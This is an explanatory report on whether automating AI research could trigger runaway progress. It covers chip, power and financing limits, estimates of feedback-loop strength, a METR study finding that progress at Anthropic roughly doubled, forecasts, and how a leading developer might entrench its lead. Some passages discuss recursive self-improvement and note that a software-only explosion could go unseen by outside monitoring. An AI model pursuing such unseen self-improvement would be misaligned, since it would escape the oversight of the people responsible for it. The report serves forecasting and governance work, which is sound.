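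AI could make chip design much faster. If a new chip takes a year to design and a year to produce in quantity, cutting design to one month reduces the total from 24 months to 13. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design right away, but a better lithography machine has to be built and installed first. Chip researchers must also test many ideas physically, which makes it harder for AI to learn from quick feedback.

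Factories take even longer to build. AI could plan construction better and robots could work through the night, but a chip factory needs specialised machines, and making those requires other specialised machines. Producing that whole chain of equipment takes much longer than putting the final parts together.

A loop with such a long generation time can sustain itself and still be slow. If each generation takes two years and doubles the number of factories, chip production grows by only 41 per cent a year. Computing power from new chips currently grows about 150 per cent a year. Robots would have to complete each generation in nine months to match that by doubling alone.

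Forethought argues that the eventual limit on doubling time could be much shorter. Fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, within days. This shows that matter can quickly organise itself into something that computes, but a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. A fly also grows on food that other organisms have made, whereas a robot economy would have to produce its own purified silicon and lithography machines.

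### From an order to a working chip

Until robots can do all this, an order for AI chips goes through a long chain of human companies:

1. Fabrication: a factory prints the processor's circuits onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer.
2. Memory: other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.
3. Packaging: a specialised plant joins the processor and the memory into one unit.
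4. Data centre: builders put up the site and its cooling, and technicians install and connect the chips.
5. Grid connection: the electricity company checks whether its network can carry the extra load, reinforces it if necessary and connects the site.
6. Operation: engineers replace faulty parts and get thousands of chips working together.

Companies can do some of this work in parallel, but the chips aren't useful until the last missing part is in place. A processor can't leave the packaging plant without its memory, and a finished building can't run without power. Doubling the output of one step may therefore add nothing until the others catch up.

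Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, expects memory to be the tightest limit. An online summary of his views, *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, describes an "enormous incoming memory crunch" and predicts that memory and processor production will hold AI back by 2030. Patel thinks power in the United States will not be a problem, because gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades can add 20 gigawatts a year.

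That would be a lot of power compared with what AI used at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the demand of the world's AI chips at just over 10 gigawatts in January, about twice what New York City uses. But if demand doubled every year, the world would need another 10 gigawatts in 2026, 20 in 2027 and 40 in 2028. Patel's 20 gigawatts a year would be too little in 2028 even if AI took all of it, unless other countries supplied the rest. Cunningham and colleagues list power among the things that may limit growth in compute.

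Power also has to reach the right place. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that empty land can't replace a site with a large grid connection, permits and equipment. Anthropic and its supplier Fluidstack avoided the wait for new connections by using five sites whose developers had already secured some of these. This works only while such sites remain. A developer that needs a new connection has to join the electricity company's queue, and local opposition can end the project before construction starts.

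AI may help engineers plan a grid connection in days, but it can't make an electrical transformer arrive sooner or force a town to accept a data centre. Once builders have a site, though, the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### The growth of compute and power

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the chips companies sell each quarter add about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier. This rate has held since 2024, down from about six times in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

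Some suppliers are growing much faster. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. It reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a unit. In January, the whole world had the equivalent of just over 15 million. Part of Broadcom's increase came from a shift to more powerful chips, since the number of TPUs it shipped grew by only about 65 per cent.

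The largest sites are growing a little faster than chip sales. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. These rates imply that the largest sites do roughly 40 per cent more computing per watt each year, so better chips relieve only part of the pressure on the grid.

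Training runs have grown faster than either. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year while supply grew 2.5 times, the largest run's share of the world's compute would double every year. Starting from 1 per cent, the largest run would need more than the entire supply within seven years. Growth in training compute will therefore have to slow unless chip production speeds up.

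The number of AI researchers a developer can run may grow faster than its raw computing power. Over one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips have improved more at running agents than in basic speed.

### Revenue, debt and chips

In the financial loop, better models earn more revenue from customers, companies spend that revenue on compute, and they use the compute to make better models. Compute was already AI companies' largest expense in early 2026, accounting for more than half of their costs in Epoch AI's analysis.

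But only part of the revenue can pay for research, because costs grow with use. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Suppose customers pay a company $10 billion a year, and the chips that serve them cost $6 billion. That leaves $4 billion for research and everything else. If use and revenue both double, $8 billion is left. If a better algorithm instead halves the cost of serving the original customers, $7 billion is left without new sales, though competitors with similar algorithms may force the company to cut its prices.

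Ordering too many chips could bankrupt a company, as Amodei has warned, but ordering too few drives customers away. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages because the company didn't have enough capacity.

Debt lets an AI developer expand its infrastructure before its revenue can cover the cost. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of borrowing for the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's annualised revenue rose to more than $47 billion by May 2026.

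About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for TPU systems. Investors lend to a company set up for the purpose, which buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75 per cent interest. The other $4.5 billion lacks that protection and pays 8.5 per cent. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at the five sites, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

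The TPU systems need more than a gigawatt, and the data centres will supply 1.43 gigawatts, so the debt is as much as $45 billion per gigawatt of working chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated the full cost per gigawatt at up to $50 billion.

Epoch concludes from this that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information instead describes capital as the main bottleneck, citing a McKinsey projection that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a total cost of nearly $7 trillion. Both could be right about different companies and years. Anthropic had fast-growing sales and suppliers willing to guarantee its debts, while a smaller developer may have neither.

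The guarantees also protect lenders better against trouble at one company than against an industry-wide slump. If demand for AI fell everywhere, Anthropic might stop paying just as Broadcom lost its other AI sales and the used chips lost their value.

The sums are becoming large even for the richest companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Spending on computing infrastructure had reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP, double its earlier share. If that share doubled every year, it would pass 22 per cent in four years. World spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch notes that a large acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. So the financial loop can outgrow the economy for a few years, but after that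 it can keep its pace only if the economy grows faster.

### How weak loops combine

AI might make the economy grow faster, and then several weak feedback loops could reinforce one another. Suppose every 10 per cent increase in AI labour improves software enough to add another 7 per cent. That 7 per cent adds 4.9, which adds 3.4, and so on, so growth fades as the total approaches 33 per cent. Now suppose better chips also add 6 per cent for every 10. Together the two loops add 13 per cent, which adds another 16.9, and growth accelerates, although neither loop could have sustained it alone.

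Cunningham and colleagues' general rule is that the strengths of the steps within a loop multiply, while the strengths of separate loops add up. A weak step can therefore ruin one loop without ruining the others.

This is why Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together and about 90 per cent for all three loops, higher than for any one loop alone. But combining loops doesn't remove their delays, so gains that depend on new chips still have to wait for those chips.

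*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research and more AI. Growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

A simplified version of the condition, with three sectors and a steady share of output going into investment, is

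f<sub>S</sub> × r<sub>S</sub> + f<sub>H</sub> × r<sub>H</sub> + f<sub>Y</sub> > 1

Here f is the share of tasks that AI does in software research (S), hardware research (H) and the production of goods and services (Y), and r is the returns to research. The three terms measure how much a one per cent increase in AI labour raises software efficiency, the computing power each dollar buys, and the output available to spend on computing power. If they add up to more than 1, that increase leads to a further increase in AI labour of more than one per cent.

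Suppose r is 0.8 for software and 5 for hardware. Fully automating software research gives 0.8, so software progress alone would fade. If AI also does 5 per cent of the tasks in hardware research and in production, the total is 0.8 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.1, and growth becomes explosive. Hardware research contributes most of the increase because its returns have been so high.

The full model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives similar results. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere makes output reach infinity within six years. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 per cent would be enough for explosive growth. Growth rises steeply near that threshold, and automating 8 per cent would already double the economy's long-run rate. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy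 about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating a task in final production.

The 13 per cent figure depends on the generous assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which means that extra AI labour never stops raising output. At a lower value, the tasks that people still do would become bottlenecks and growth would trail off. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important. They show that AI can overcome them by taking over new tasks fast enough, but the model can't predict how fast that will happen.

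The six-year figure leaves these bottlenecks out too, and physical limits on building compute could delay explosive growth further. An economy just past the threshold might also take many decades to explode. The result is better evidence that modest automation outside software could matter than that growth will explode by any particular date.

### Chips already on order

If an intelligence explosion needs more chips, it will probably take years, and outsiders will be able to see much of it coming. Epoch uses satellite images and permits to follow 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Governments could see new factories and power stations being built and would have time to decide how to respond. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside a building are serving customers or running AI systems that do research, so a software-only explosion could happen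 without any visible change to the buildings.

New chips would probably arrive during such an explosion anyway. Anthropic's TPU systems are due in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, or roughly one every four weeks. Even if chip production stayed at its current level, a year's output would almost double the world's AI computing power. The earlier example of ten doublings in 20 months, at an r of 1.5, assumed a fixed stock of chips. At the current growth rate, the world's stock would more than quadruple in that time, so the doublings could come faster.

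Growing compute matters even more if r is below 1, because software progress then settles at a steady rate instead of slowing down indefinitely. If AI does all the research and its effort rises in proportion to both chips and efficiency, then

growth rate of efficiency = growth rate of chips × r / (1 − r)

If a developer's research chips double every nine months and r is 0.7, algorithmic efficiency settles into a steady pace, doubling about every four months. That is roughly twice the recent pace if efficiency has been tripling each year. If r is 0.5, efficiency doubles only every nine months. Either pace lasts only as long as the supply of chips keeps growing.

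The delay before new factories open therefore matters most if software progress runs out early. Forethought describes three plausible courses. In one, software and chip research are too weak to speed up AI progress, which continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until factories and robots multiply. In another, a software explosion is large enough to make factories faster to build, so progress speeds up again before the first explosion visibly slows. In the third, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows. Governments and investors might mistake that slowdown for the end of the explosion while AI is still working on the chips and factories that would restart it years later.

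## What the measurements show so far

How soon software progress runs out depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to put a number on this. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In their calculation, progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or chips if

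returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set returns to research, the r of the growth model, at 1. They set the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They had almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculated how large that response would have to be, which is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent more research effort for each extra point.

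Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The real gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. For 2026, they use the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent per point. The product of the three quantities, which this report calls the loop strength, is then a little under 0.6.

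At that strength, each improvement leads to a smaller one, so a 10 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency eventually levels off at about 24 per cent. Further progress then requires more people, more chips or a stronger feedback loop.

### How far the inputs could move the answer

The fourfold gain is the least reliable input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a METR survey from earlier in 2026 in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The estimate of r is not much more reliable, because studies of algorithmic progress disagree widely. The table shows the loop strength for different combinations of the gain and r, assuming that research effort triples every year and everything else stays as in the original calculation.

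| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Staff 1.4 times as productive | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3 times | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most optimistic combination gives a value above 1, and even that value is a little too high. If methods have improved tenfold a year rather than threefold, each gain in efficiency must have added less capability than the figure of 6.5 implies, which cancels part of the increase.

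Another problem is that the survey asked people about their own output, whereas the calculation should use the effect on research as a whole, including experiments that AI can't speed up. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, four times the labour gives only twice the research effort, and the loop strength falls from 0.56 to 0.28.

However, 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the latest models may be close to the threshold because AI's usefulness to researchers has probably grown faster towards the end. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each of those points would have been worth just over 15 per cent, enough to reach the threshold.

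The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, but the models trained with the most compute also tend to be the newest and to use the best methods. Unless the comparison adjusts for this, it counts gains from better algorithms as gains from compute. The figure also assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute, which would not hold if the number of chips were fixed and many methods helped only at large scale.

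The calculation also leaves out two other loops. In one, higher revenue buys more chips, though slowly. In the other, AI can make models need less compute to run, which lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. The strengths of separate loops add up, so a core loop with a strength of 0.6 would need only another 0.4 from these two to pass the threshold.

So far, running more AI agents as researchers seems to help less than one might expect. In July 2026, METR published tests in which agents tried to speed up training of the small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had nearly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and the returns from spending more on them fell much more slowly. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare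 research by agents to apple picking, in which the agents soon strip the low branches and adding more agents yields little more fruit.

### Ramez Naam's lower estimate

The futurist Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That means a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, much further from the threshold than the nearly 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

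Ordinary changes to their assumptions produce a figure as low as his. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the figure falls that low if the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic is replaced with the 1.4-fold gain at the bottom of METR's survey. Keeping the fourfold gain but assuming that algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year has almost the same effect.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the value of a more capable model without surveys, using what a company spends on running AI researchers. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of a model. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, and divides its budget sensibly, then 10 per cent more copies raise research effort by about 1 per cent. One ECI point then raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent, which again puts the loop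 strength between 0.1 and 0.2. To reach the threshold, the company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI.

No developer has published that share, so the tenth is only an illustration. The studies behind the 16 to 35 per cent are also out of date, because they were done when better models mostly gave better answers to short questions. A model that can finish a day's work unaided may be worth far more than extra copies of one that can't.

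Much of Naam's scepticism comes from how AI performs on real research. In OpenAI's records for the first seven months of 2026, agents succeeded without help on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80 per cent of those that would take roughly 15 minutes. From GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score, Naam would have expected 80 per cent success on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. The results for July were no better than the average for the whole period.

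This gap doesn't by itself mean the loop is weak. An agent that needs help on half its tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time, and the loop depends on how much research gets done, whether by people or agents. The recorded results have also improved since Naam used them. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing two-to-four-hour tasks without help twice as often as in March.

Naam expects AI progress to be very rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, with superhuman performance in areas such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. He doubts that progress will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough, but he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

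### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these figures come from outside the companies. METR's study of Anthropic had much better data. METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

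thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of what Anthropic provided. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for compute and for spending on agents, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR considered relevant.

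The main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. Drawing also on the interviews and other data, METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

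METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in progress, since compute was growing no faster than before. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it called very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

AI still helped mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that its independent work would soon matter more. Some of the staff's own estimates were far higher than METR's. The Indian Express reports that staff using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and a researcher who works faster doesn't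 speed up the whole company by the same factor.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next twelve months and found no evidence of a major limit in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. This finding is the most relevant to the frictions in earlier sections, but METR had little confidence in it because its view of the possible limits had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

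Anthropic redacted parts of the full report of about 100 pages, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR's team disagreed on some points, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) on NewsBreak, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole.

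Even the 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast by comparison. The result also depends on models that outsiders haven't seen. thezvi notes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

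### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had published lower estimates before METR's study. In its August 2026 risk report, the company stated that AI was making its research significantly faster but had probably not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. In late September, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. A later figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. METR explained that its own estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

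The August statement and METR's result differ less than they appear to. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared one period with an earlier one. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than double. But researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so AI's full effect must be larger. METR nevertheless concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration.

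Since the study came out, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has agreed with many of its conclusions but maintains it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. He promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

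The doubling surprised some well-informed people. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their surprise is a reason to be less confident in any estimate of the loop's strength.

### Why progress can double in pace and stay there

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress permanently faster, as long as chips and staff keep growing. Suppose growth in chips and staff would by itself raise a company's ECI score by 10 points a year, and the loop has a strength of 0.5. Those 10 points lead to better research that adds another 5, those 5 add 2.5, and so on towards a total of 20. Progress speeds up to twice its pace without the loop, then stays at that pace. If the company stopped adding chips and staff, progress would slow down.

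In general, the pace settles at

1 / (1 − loop strength)

times what it would be without the loop. A strength of 0.6 makes progress 2.5 times as fast, 0.8 makes it five times as fast and 0.9 ten times. Progress could therefore become dramatically faster without ever becoming self-sustaining.

To explain METR's figure of 1.9, the loop strength would have to be about 0.47, or 0.42 if AI caused only 80 per cent of the increase. Both values are much closer to the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues than to Naam's 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up progress by only 11 to 25 per cent. Naam could still be right if most of the acceleration had causes other than AI, or if it came largely from staff learning to use coding agents, which is a one-time gain.

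This calculation can't show that the loop is below the threshold, because it assumes that the pace has already settled. If the loop were above the threshold, the pace of progress would also double before it tripled. Anthropic's staff, compute for experiments and spending on agents also changed during the year. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress speeds up while such inputs stay fixed, and nobody has observed Anthropic under those conditions.

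### Measurements that would settle it

Another year of index scores would help show how strong the loop is. If scores keep rising at about 1.9 times the old rate while chips and staff grow as before, the loop has probably settled below the threshold of 1. If scores rise at 3 and then 6 times the old rate, the loop is either above 1 or getting stronger as models improve. A small change, such as a rise from 1.9 to 2.5, won't be informative because it would stay within METR's confidence interval.

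The measured trend also depends on how analysts draw the curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits eight kinds of curve to capability scores, from a constant rate of progress to faster forms of growth. It repeats the fits with four ways of deciding which models count as the frontier. One of these connects record-setting models with straight lines, so that a company doesn't appear to improve faster just because it releases models more often. This matters for a developer that now finishes a new model every month or two.

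Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test, a randomised trial inside a company to measure how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. If the models were five ECI points apart, teams with the better one would have to produce about 2.2 times as much useful research as the others to meet the threshold of 15 per cent a point, which compounds. At 9 per cent a point, they would produce only about 1.5 times as much. A moderate number of teams would be enough to detect that difference, provided the company counts improvements that survive testing instead of lines of code.

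Chan and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper has more than twenty authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, want governments to require standard reports. These would cover the share of research contributions that AI produces, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI. The spending figures alone would replace the guess of a tenth in the low estimate of the loop's strength. They would also improve estimates of r. OpenAI's use of compute for internal coding agents has grown so quickly that research effort may now be rising much faster than threefold a year. If so, the same progress in algorithms would imply a lower r.

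### Forecasts of how large an explosion would be

In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was a 20 per cent chance among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction. A little over a year later, one company appears to be nearly halfway to a tripled pace.

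Some people now extrapolate to much earlier dates. Benjamin Todd, who had doubted that AI was greatly speeding up research, says that if the trend in Anthropic's automation index continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection uses only a few months of data and assumes that the last tasks will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

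Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's forecast starts from full automation. They gave a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would then fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. If METR is right, Anthropic is already making two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. But Anthropic has had a growing stock of chips, whereas Davidson and Houlden were forecasting what software could achieve alone.

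Chan and colleagues expect more if no bottlenecks appear. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. They use central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. These estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose title states their conclusion: *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

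They are more cautious about the present. They judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues agrees, but this is weak confirmation because both groups rely on the same few studies. The two forecasts of the explosion's size are not independent either, since Davidson helped write both. The tenfold figure also doesn't account for compute shortages, data shortages, slow training runs or tasks that are hard to automate. Chan and colleagues discuss all four and find the evidence on them mixed, indirect or missing.

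## Whether the first developer would pull away

Two developers can stay the same distance apart in time while one's AI becomes vastly more capable than the other's. The lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, while the lead in capability is how much better the leader's AI is today.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the leader is three months ahead. The leader's algorithms are then about 1.3 times as efficient as the follower's (3^0.25). If progress is ten times as fast and the lead is still three months, the leader's algorithms are about 16 times as efficient (3^2.5).

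The lead stays at three months if each developer speeds up only when its own AI reaches a certain level. The follower reaches that level three months after the leader, which spends those months improving ten times as fast. If both developers instead speed up on the same day, for example because both can buy the same AI research assistant, the leader's algorithms stay 1.3 times as efficient and its lead shrinks to nine days. The gap in capability widens only while the leader has a way to speed up its research that the follower lacks.

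If each improvement helps produce the next, the gap also depends on r. The table shows the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's, using the growth equation with fixed chips, β = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months. Both developers follow the same curve, with the follower always three months behind.

| Months since the leader started | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
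| 6 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 12 | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| 18 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 52 |

At r = 1.5, most of the gap opens in the last few weeks before the equation reaches infinity. Real progress would reach a limit before then, and if both developers face the same limit, the follower would reach it three months after the leader and catch up. So even a lead that grows this fast may be temporary, unless the leader uses it to stop the follower.

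### What widens the gap

The leading developer can use its best model for its own research and keep it from everyone else. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei's argument that a company could turn a temporary lead into a durable one this way, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

More chips widen the gap too. Suppose two developers have equally good algorithms, but one has twice the chips and therefore twice the research effort. At λ = 0.5, it progresses about 1.4 times as fast. In a year, the smaller developer makes the progress that the larger one makes in eight and a half months, so it falls another three and a half months behind. This calculation assumes that the smaller developer learns nothing from the leader and that problems don't get harder as the leader moves ahead.

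Secrecy matters because algorithms are easy to pass on. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and competitors built their own models on it. Leading companies now have more reason to keep such a discovery to themselves. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report partly because the details could help other developers go faster. If that is right, at least part of Anthropic's recent speed comes from knowledge a rival could use, not just from more chips or better staff.

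A developer can also keep a whole model for internal use. Rivals then can't study its answers or buy access to it for their own research.

### How rivals catch up

A follower has a natural advantage because the leader has already made the mistakes. If one idea in twenty works, the leader needs about twenty experiments to find it, but a rival who hears which one worked needs only one. Researchers who change jobs can carry that knowledge with them even if they take no documents. Sometimes a rival can reproduce a result knowing only that it is possible.

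Rivals can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that many people believe Chinese developers made much of their recent progress this way, though several of those developers deny it. Western companies have made distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide their models' chains of thought, which are especially useful to copy.

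Distillation can help a follower approach the best model it has access to, but not models the leader has never released. If companies keep their best models private for longer, followers that rely on distillation will be further behind.

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, would get around this. The thief would catch up at once but would still need chips to use the model. With a quarter of the leader's chips and λ = 0.5, it would progress half as fast and be three months behind again after six months. One theft closes the gap only briefly, unless the thief also has comparable computing power or keeps stealing.

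Rivals are also automating their own research. If Anthropic or OpenAI crosses the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, the other may be only weeks away.

Frictions can also help a follower, because the leader runs into them first. Whether they do depends on whether the friction ends for everyone at the same time. If the leader has to wait six months for a new kind of chip that goes on sale to everyone on the same day, a follower three months behind catches up during the wait. But if every developer needs six months to build a new set of practice environments, the follower catches up only temporarily, because the leader finishes building three months earlier and regains its lead.

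### Seven weeks at the top

No developer has stayed ahead for long since GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

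That count treats each model separately, so it includes times when a company overtook its own model. Globaia, a website that charts global trends, uses the same index and counts 12 changes between companies from GPT-4 to November 2026. At least five of the 17 changes must therefore have been within a single company.

Frequent changes in which company has the best model can also be misleading about how the companies compare. Suppose two equally good developers each release a model every four months, with their releases two months apart. The lead will change every two months even though neither falls behind the other in research.

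In October 2026, the scores of three leading companies were very close, within three points of one another. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166.

The gap then widened. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Epoch AI notes that this score was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, but is only one data point. Between August 2025 and September 2026, the record had risen from 150 to 169, or about one and a half points a month, so a five-point lead equalled about three and a half months of progress. OpenAI may have reduced that lead when it released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2.

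Different systems lead on other measures. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had set a record in mathematics while Fable 5.1 remained ahead in software engineering. A lead in software engineering probably matters more for recursive self-improvement, but mathematical ability may help AI find better algorithms.

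### Open and Chinese models

The gap is wider between the best models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. From January to late May 2026, open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models on the index, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI puts the gap in scores at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

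To calculate the delay, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5 per cent of the simulations Epoch ran to account for uncertainty in the scores. Under a stricter test that required the open-weight model to have a higher estimated score, the average delay would be six months.

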